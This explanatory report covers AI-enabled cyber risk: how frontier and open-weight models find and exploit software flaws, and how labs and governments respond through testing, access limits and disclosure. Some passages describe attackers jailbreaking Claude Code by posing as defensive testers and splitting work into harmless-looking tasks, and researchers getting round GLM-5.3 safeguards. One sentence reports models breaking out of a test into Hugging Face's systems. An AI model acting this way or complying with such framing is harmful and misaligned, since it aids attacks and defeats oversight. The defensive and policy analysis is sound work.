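# How governments and AI labs have responded to AI-enabled cyber risk: testing, access and vulnerability disclosure

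## What is AI-enabled cyber risk, and what can be done about it?

AI-enabled cyber risk is the danger that AI will make attacks on computer systems cheaper, faster or more common. Since 2025, much of the concern has been about software flaws. The most capable AI models, called frontier models, can read a program's code, find mistakes that its developers missed and write working attacks on them. Security teams use the same models to find and repair those mistakes first. OpenAI acknowledged in a 2026 statement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that better models can strengthen defences but can also "enable attacks at unprecedented speed and scale".

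Typically, someone finds a software flaw, someone writes an attack that uses it, the software's maintainers write a fix, and users install the fix. AI can speed up each of these steps, though not equally.

### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should not allow. The official US definition, in NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability*, also covers weak procedures, so a help desk that resets passwords for any caller has a vulnerability too. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* describes an exploit as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system, and this tool can be code or a procedure. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

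One flaw from 2026, which its finders named Copy Fail, went through all the stages in public. It was in the kernel, or core, of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, from 2017 until the spring of 2026. According to the security blog HackingPassion, three separate changes to the kernel, each harmless on its own, combined to create it. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* explains that a user with no special rights could overwrite four bytes in the kernel's in-memory copy of any file they could read, and from there become "root", the account with complete control of the machine. The flaw scored 7.8 out of 10 for severity, and one reason it didn't score higher is that the attacker first needed an ordinary account on the target, though on a server shared by many customers, every customer has one.

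For most of those nine years Copy Fail was a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no patch because the people who could fix it don't know about it. People often use the term more loosely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel…* applies it to a flaw that already had a patch when the public heard of it. CERT/CC, a long-standing American centre for coordinating flaw reports, avoids the term altogether. Zero-days are also bought and sold. HackingPassion reports that Zerodium, a broker that bought them until it went quiet in 2025, listed prices of up to $500,000 for good Linux flaws of this type.

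Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, found Copy Fail using Xint Code, an AI tool that belongs to Theori's platform for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Lee had noticed something about the kernel, so he gave the tool that observation and had it scan all of the kernel's cryptography code. According to HackingPassion, Copy Fail was at the top of the results about an hour later, along with other serious flaws. Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, the finders' own page, credits the discovery to the tool. The tool does deserve credit, but Theori has a product to promote, and Lee chose where to look. Once an expert had a good hunch, little searching remained, and an attacker with the same hunch and a comparable tool would have needed no longer than he did.

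Writing the exploit was also fairly easy. Many flaws of this type can be exploited only with lucky timing or with adjustments for each version of Linux, but Copy Fail needed neither. A 732-byte script worked unchanged on the four Linux distributions in the finders' demonstration. Theori published its exploit so that defenders could check their own machines and confirm that the patch worked, but anyone else could download it too.

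The patch came from the kernel's maintainers, the people responsible for its code. Maintainers of open-source projects are often unpaid volunteers. Lee reported the flaw to them privately on 23 March 2026. Nine days later, on 1 April, they committed a fix to the kernel's code, mostly by undoing an optimisation from 2017. The flaw received its public catalogue number on 22 April, and the finders announced it on 29 April. Security researchers call this practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it later coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Its weak point in open source is that the fix can become public before the announcement. In this case the fix was public for four weeks beforehand, and a close reader of the code could have worked backwards from it to the flaw.

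Getting the fix onto people's machines then took the longest. A fix in the kernel's code protects nobody until distributions, such as Ubuntu and Debian, package it and the people who run the machines install it. On Friday 1 May, two days after the announcement, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Repaired kernel versions already existed (The Hacker News, 2026), but the victims had not yet installed one.

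Defenders have even less time when attackers don't need an account. React2Shell, a flaw in React, a toolkit behind many websites, let attackers run commands on a server over the internet without logging in. It received the maximum severity score of 10. According to the finder's own timeline in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025), he reported the flaw on 29 November 2025, the patch and announcement came out together on 3 December, and a working exploit was circulating about 30 hours later. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's national response team, JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which several attackers broke into the same victim within a short period, and the damage included a defaced website. Attackers and defenders were in this race long before language models could write exploits. A model that can read a patch and work out what it fixes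 would further shorten the time attackers need.

### Why the same skill serves both sides

A security engineer tested whether late-2025 models could do that on React2Shell itself. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes how Andrew MacPherson wanted to know how much an OpenAI coding model could contribute to real vulnerability research. He first showed the model the patch and asked it to identify the flaw, but this failed, as did many more prompts. He then led the model through an experienced tester's routine of setting up a copy of the software, looking for places where an attacker could get in, and sending malformed input to those places (fuzzing). The first attempts did not cleanly reproduce React2Shell, but the model turned up odd behaviour that he had not been looking for, and within a week he had found and reported new vulnerabilities in React. The React team published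 three of them on 11 December.

This is one success, chosen by the company that sells the model, and an expert guided much of the work. Still, MacPherson studied a known flaw, attacked a test copy and found new ways in. A criminal would have taken the same steps before deciding whom to tell.

A dual-use capability serves both defence and attack. Much technology is dual-use, but in security the overlap is close to complete, because a working exploit is the only convincing proof that a flaw matters. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may be about to patch the code or may have stolen it, and the wording doesn't show which. Refusing all such requests would also block defenders, and OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions had caused friction for people doing legitimate work.

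AI can favor attackers even when it gives both sides the same help, because they need help with different steps. An attacker has to find a flaw and exploit it, while a defender has to find it, repair it, and get the repair onto every affected machine. Suppose that attackers need 20 days to build an exploit after a patch comes out and that a hospital needs 30 days to install the patch. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If a model cuts the attackers' work to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days, although it is no slower than before and the flaw is no worse. To get back to 10 days of exposure, it would have to install the patch in 11 days. But much of the delay comes from testing the update on medical equipment and finding a night when the system can go down, and a model that is better at reading code barely speeds up that work.

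If searchers report 100 flaws a month to a project whose maintainers can repair only 60, the backlog grows by 40 every month, and someone else with a similar model may find any of the unrepaired flaws independently. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, written when flaws were found more slowly, already says that knowledge of a flaw can add to the attacker's advantage when the people running the software can't deal with it.

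There is also a good case that AI could favor defenders. Once installed, a patch closes a flaw to every attacker, and software makers can use a model to check their code before release, when attackers can't yet target it. Over many years, this could leave attackers far fewer flaws to find. The argument that AI favors attackers therefore holds only as long as AI speeds up finding flaws more than it speeds up fixing them.

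### Four responses, and who controls them

Governments and AI companies can affect those rates in four main ways. They can test a model before its release, restrict who may use it, report the flaws it finds, and help people fix systems faster.

Testing is the first step, because the developer has the model before anyone else and can measure how well it finds and exploits flaws. A government can do the same if the developer gives it access, by agreement or under a law. Testing doesn't protect anyone by itself, but the developer and the government can use the results to judge how much protection the model needs, and how soon.

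Restricting access is mostly up to the developer. A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse certain requests, scan traffic for signs that users are working on attacks, and give vetted users more freedom than the public. These measures don't work for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls who runs them or with what safeguards. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. If so, restricting access gives defenders more time, and its value depends on how they use that time.

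Whoever runs the model decides whether to report the vulnerabilities it finds, but someone has to be able to receive the report. Large software makers have staff and a published address for this. In July 2026, CISA and the US National Security Agency, together with Japanese and Dutch counterparts, issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* to get more organisations to set up such a channel. Reporting to open-source projects is harder. OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source code, points out in its *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures with Open Source Software* that many scattered contributors build these projects, so it can be unclear who should read the report.

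Faster fixes depend on software makers and maintainers, who write the patches, and on system operators such as hospitals, banks and web hosts, who install them. These groups have the least say over AI. Government agencies and AI developers can't install patches on other people's servers, but they can encourage and fund repairs. CISA's catalogue shows operators which flaws they need to fix urgently, and OpenAI promised $10 million in free use of its models to teams with a record of finding and repairing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

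### From 2023 to early 2026

The first company frameworks for dangerous capabilities date from 2023 and did not focus mainly on cyberattacks. That September, Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, published a policy that sorted models into safety levels, modeled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company promised to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards fell behind. It called AI a dual-use technology and listed cyber threats among the possible misuses, but it addressed biological weapons first and left cyber tests for later. The policy returned to cyberattacks only in a tentative description of the fourth level, at which security professionals would mainly mean attacks involving AI when they talked about cybersecurity. Anthropic was still revising the policy in May 2026.

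OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023 with a graded scale for cyber skills. A model rated "Medium" if it made attackers markedly more productive at key tasks, for instance by more than halving the time needed. It rated "High" if, without human help, it could develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan. It rated "Critical" if it could produce working zero-day exploits across all software projects, or devise and execute new attacks on well-defended targets given only a goal. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that still rated Critical with them.

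OpenAI described these thresholds as speculative, and one of its assumptions now looks weak. It left vulnerability discovery out of the lowest level on the ground that the harm lay in building an exploit and using it against a target. But the exploit for Copy Fail was only a few hundred bytes, while the flaw took nine years to find.

Governments set up their own testing bodies in the same months. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the close of an international summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it would examine new models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. The US Department of Commerce announced an American counterpart that same week in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*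 (2023). The American institute would sit inside NIST, write standards for testing and for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study new risks.

In February 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* focused the institute's work on cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and excluded bias and freedom of speech. The minister, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with the list from 2023. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the secretary complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation,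 and told the centre to resist "burdensome" foreign rules on American technology. The centre was also to make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity first on the list. Cyber testing therefore continued in both countries despite the new priorities, though in the US it depended on developers' consent.

The models improved quickly in the second half of 2025. One of OpenAI's tests was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model breaks into prepared systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version specialised for programming, scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said it would now plan as though each new model might reach High. When it released GPT-5.2-Codex on 18 December, it judged the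 model to be still below that level. It also opened an invitation-only pilot to give its most capable models, with fewer refusals, to security professionals with a record of responsible disclosure and to organisations with a clear defensive purpose.

On 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that tied permission for riskier security work to a user's identity and standing. Automated monitors watched for suspicious activity, and OpenAI warned that they might interfere with ordinary security work while it adjusted them. Researchers who needed more permissive models could ask for an invitation. OpenAI prohibited all users, including these researchers, from using the models to steal data, make or spread malware, or test a system without its owner's permission.

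## How much do AI models help attackers?

On 7 April 2026, two months after OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to offer to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

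### What Mythos Preview could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. Researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where the flaws might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with an exploit to demonstrate the vulnerability. To cover a large project, the researchers ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then read the reports and filtered out the trivial ones.

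The model found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, many of them ten or twenty years old. Most of the flaws Anthropic described were memory errors, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Anthropic focused on these partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically, which rules out false reports from the model. The model also found logic flaws, where the code runs without errors but allows something its designers meant to forbid.

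One of the memory errors was in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every large video service uses. A video frame can consist of several slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to, with the number 65,535 meaning "no slice yet". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so this normally causes no trouble. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, one of which gets the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes data where it shouldn't. Someone who reads the code closely can see that 65,535 has two meanings. Researchers had spent years feeding FFmpeg millions of randomly generated videos, but a random video is very unlikely to have a frame with that many slices.

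Carlini and colleagues gave a cost or a time for five of their cases:

| Software | Flaw | What an attacker gains | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | Unknown, 27 years old | Can crash the machine remotely | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs, which also produced several dozen other findings |
| FFmpeg | Unknown, 16 years old | Probably little, as it is hard to exploit | About $10,000 for several hundred runs, which also found other flaws |
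| FreeBSD | Unknown, 17 years old | Full control from anywhere on the internet | Several hours |
| Linux (first case) | Known and patched | Full control from an ordinary account, in some configurations | Under $1,000, half a day |
| Linux (second case) | Known and patched | Same as above | Under $2,000, less than a day |

The fairer price for finding the OpenBSD flaw is $20,000, the cost of all thousand runs. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

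The biggest improvement was in writing exploits. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from websites, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer, so these were not complete attacks on a Firefox user. In another test, Mythos Preview received a list of 100 known Linux flaws, picked 40 that looked exploitable, and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked it to find ways of taking over remote machines, and had a complete exploit the next morning. In a follow-up, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote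 that they had been most worried by the model's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

In the FreeBSD case, the model did everything after the first request by itself. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of data and only 200 would fit at a time, so the model split it over six messages to the server. A security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. People did more in the browser attacks. The model built the first stage by itself, and the researchers then worked with it to take the attack further. In one case, visiting a web page was enough to let an attacker write to the core of the visitor's operating system. Several thousand scans of Linux found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model could not get past Linux's other defences to exploit them. In all of these tests, the model worked on an isolated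 copy of the target, with no security team trying to stop it.

Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, leaving hacking out of the training isn't enough to prevent the skill, and any company that improves a model's coding may also make it better at hacking.

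Outsiders could check little of this in April. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of most of them. It published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the unpublished reports, so that it could later prove it had already written the reports. Anthropic extrapolated from 198 reports, which contractors had reviewed by hand, to estimate that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. The contractors' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of those 198 reports.

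### Was it really a leap?

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests. In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It collected about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. The models had been tested on different benchmarks, so Epoch AI combined the scores into a single index. It then plotted each model's score against its release date and measured how far Mythos Preview was above the straight-line trend since early 2025.

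Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend. If progress had continued at the earlier pace, a model this good would have appeared around November 2026. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, but even three months would be a real jump. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found that the two models had looked equal because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and because several of the tests were too easy to separate them.

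The index has weaknesses. Many of its scores come from the developers' own publications, and Epoch AI sometimes had to estimate the highest achievable score. One benchmark, ExploitGym, tests models on 898 real software flaws, but its creators think only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack that earns a point. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, though it found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. The British government's testers reached a similar conclusion. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it.

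The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142% more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in April than in an average 2025 period, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just promised up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a huge codebase.

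A clearer test came from curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library that its maintainers had reportedly already scanned with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools, but curl is only one project, and its code has unusually few flaws. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws are serious.

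The clearest gain was in turning flaws into attacks. Defenders use exploits too, but they could already find many of their flaws with public models, while attackers had lacked an easy way to exploit the flaws they found.

### What attackers have done with AI

The best-known case predates Mythos Preview. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company and split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless.

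Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. It mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve moving from reconnaissance to attack or decide what data to take.

Some security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could use to check whether the same group had attacked them. The attackers had mostly relied on ordinary hacking tools that anyone can download. Anthropic also said that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its work. The 80–90% figure doesn't measure how much the model helped. If scripts and a few more hackers could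 have done the same work, the model saved the attackers labour without giving them a new ability.

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, with ransom demands that sometimes reached $500,000. OpenAI wrote in October that the groups it had banned were adding AI to their old methods to work faster, and had not gained new offensive abilities from its models. In November, Google described malware that used a language model to generate commands while it was running. Russian military hackers had used one such program, which relied on an open-weight Chinese model, against Ukraine.

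By 2026, few experts still treated misuse as hypothetical. The blogger foxphilip notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report discussed cyber risk largely in hypothetical terms in 2025, but its 2026 edition cited real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups. Still, the cases from 2025 mostly involve familiar methods carried out with less labour, so they provide little evidence of what criminals would do with a model that can reliably write new exploits.

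### How fast the skill spreads

Restricting Mythos Preview could give defenders more time, but only until someone released a comparable open-weight model. Several groups have tried to measure how long that takes.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, such as analysing a program or breaking weak encryption, and in simulated company networks where they had to carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks had 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The strongest open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026. On the short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. On the network test it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. Open-weight models therefore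 lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks.

The American government's testers at CAISI agreed with the lower figure. Their *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. Lyptus Research instead measured the longest tasks that models can do, based on how long each task would take a human. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, Lyptus found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models were also about 5.7 months behind closed ones. At that rate, an open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

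Chinese developers may have narrowed the gap partly by learning from American models. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 was an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, meaning that Z.ai had trained it on those models' answers. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

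In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. At first only selected security partners could use it. Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* notes that Z.ai held back the weights while it did more safety work. It then released them for anyone to download. The company advertised a score of 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, ahead of the best models that Anthropic and OpenAI offered to the public. This is weak evidence, because Epoch AI warned in June that the best models were already near the top of what CyberGym can measure.

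Anthropic's own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), was more worrying. It found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. By that measure, an openly available model had almost caught up within about five months.

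Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it on Epoch AI's index at the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. The results can all be right if GLM-5.3 is strong at writing single exploits and weaker at long operations, where AISI had found the larger gap for GLM-5.2. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in showing that Z.ai's openness is dangerous.

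*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 in October on Firefox, which millions of people were using. The model was given security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It worked out what the fixes repaired and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. For the most recent versions, it also had to use a second, unpublished flaw.

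The $1,000 understates the cost of becoming an attacker, because the researchers first spent more than $100,000 on preparing the environment and on trial runs. They spent about as much trying to break into Google Chrome and never succeeded. But an attacker who has done the preparation can reuse it for each new release, and can share or sell it.

Safeguards would not have stopped them. Ament and colleagues described the task as a security exercise and met no refusals from any company that hosted the model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none of these techniques worked on the protected Claude models they tested. People who have a model's weights can often train away its refusals entirely. Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long run in its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude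 Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Is there evidence of harm at scale?

Evidence of harm could include a clear increase over previous years in the number of victims, or in the number of flaws that criminals exploit before a patch exists. Attackers might also start exploiting flaws much sooner after patches are released. A large rise in reported vulnerabilities is not evidence of harm, because defenders can produce the same rise by searching harder. To attribute any increase in harm to AI, investigators would also need evidence such as a company's records of how attackers used its model, or traces of a model in the attackers' tools.

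The public evidence does not yet reach that standard. The researcher Nathan Lambert found that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. Blanco reports that Lambert saw this as weakening the case for a ban on open models. The launch of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe either. Both are evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. Attackers may lack the skill to set up a model properly, or stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws may still work well enough for them.

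But a month is a short time, and victims often discover a break-in much later. An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on private hardware also leaves no records with Z.ai, so investigators may never learn which model was involved. The November 2025 case became known because the attackers used Anthropic's servers, where the company could see their activity.

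## How do AI labs decide that a model needs special restrictions?

A developer has to choose a model's restrictions before release, when nobody has had a chance to misuse it. Records of past attacks are little help then, so developers rely on tests of what the model can do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published levels of ability, called capability thresholds, at which they promise stronger safeguards. The three companies use different scales, so one company's rating doesn't show how another would rate the same model.

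### The thresholds and who applies them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta version from 2023. It dropped the lower levels and kept two:

| Level | A model reaches it if it can | What OpenAI must then do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations | Protect the model from theft, add safeguards against misuse before release, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
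| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a broad goal | Have sufficient safeguards during development too, even if it never releases the model, and halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must be |

Under OpenAI's ratings, a High model makes familiar kinds of attack easier to carry out in large numbers, while a Critical model could create a threat without precedent. In both cases OpenAI aims to prevent what it calls severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High for cyber skills.

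OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without waiting for the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it.

OpenAI has also dropped its rule that a model must be rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place before release. It can now release a High or even a Critical model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI had good reason to drop the old test, because a model that refuses to write exploits will score badly on an exploit-writing test even though anyone who gets around the refusals can still use that ability. OpenAI now measures the ability and the safeguards separately, but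 it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so the decision depends much more on judgement.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

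The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a single cyber level. A model reaches it if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm. Before the general release of such a model, the company must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal body must approve the case.

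Anthropic's policy gave the company more freedom. The October 2024 revision treated cyber operations as an ability to keep investigating and set no threshold that would trigger fixed duties. It mentioned phased releases and tiered access as possible responses, and Anthropic later used both with Mythos Preview.

### How OpenAI assessed Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first test of OpenAI's rules for the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert opinions and a few days of tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through tools.

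OpenAI was already tightening its security that summer because other models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for models meant for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. If the monitoring detected a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

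Whether OpenAI kept to its own framework is debatable. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified the necessary safeguards. It promised a revision on 18 August, restarted the large training run on 28 August, and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). That announcement also required safeguards for a Critical model to stop malicious users from attacking well-defended systems with it, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. OpenAI can reasonably argue that this specified the standard. But setting a threshold in advance is supposed to prevent a lab from writing the standard while preparing the first model that has to meet it, as OpenAI did.

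The tests behind the designation began with ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks on V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Google Chrome. For each of the 41 flaws, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch, but no example of an attack. It can earn up to 16 points, starting with one for reaching the faulty code and rising to all 16 if it can run arbitrary code. The score combines the points from five attempts.

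Astra scored 100%, even on the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, warns that this result may be inflated because the older flaws could have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to break in.

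OpenAI therefore built an internal version with 20 high-severity V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026, after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, while generating much less text. It also found two zero-days outside the test and used them in its attack, and OpenAI began reporting both to the maintainers. The zero-days are better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra could not have memorised unpublished flaws.

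OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system that are both widely used and well defended. They gave it the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. After that, they could step in only for safety or to check results, so they couldn't suggest where to look or stop it from following dead ends, as a researcher working with a model usually does.

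After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. When the browser opened a prepared file, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra went from an ordinary account to complete control of the operating system in less than 12 hours. In April, by comparison, Anthropic's researchers had worked with Mythos Preview on the later stages of its browser attacks.

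Irregular, the testing company that later assessed GLM-5.3, examined Astra before its release. Its results appear in the system card along with OpenAI's own:

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (run by OpenAI) | Work out how a program functions without its source code, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench (run by OpenAI) | Break software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain its models | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
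| FrontierCyber (run by Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (run by Irregular) | Complete a long attack at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra improves on Sol by a large margin on every test. Whether it meets the definition of Critical, which requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, is less clear. OpenAI described only two such successes in detail, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI was still prudent to choose the higher rating, since tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and an attacker may have more time or better tools than the testers. But the rating put little burden on OpenAI, which released the model two days later.

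### What OpenAI required before release

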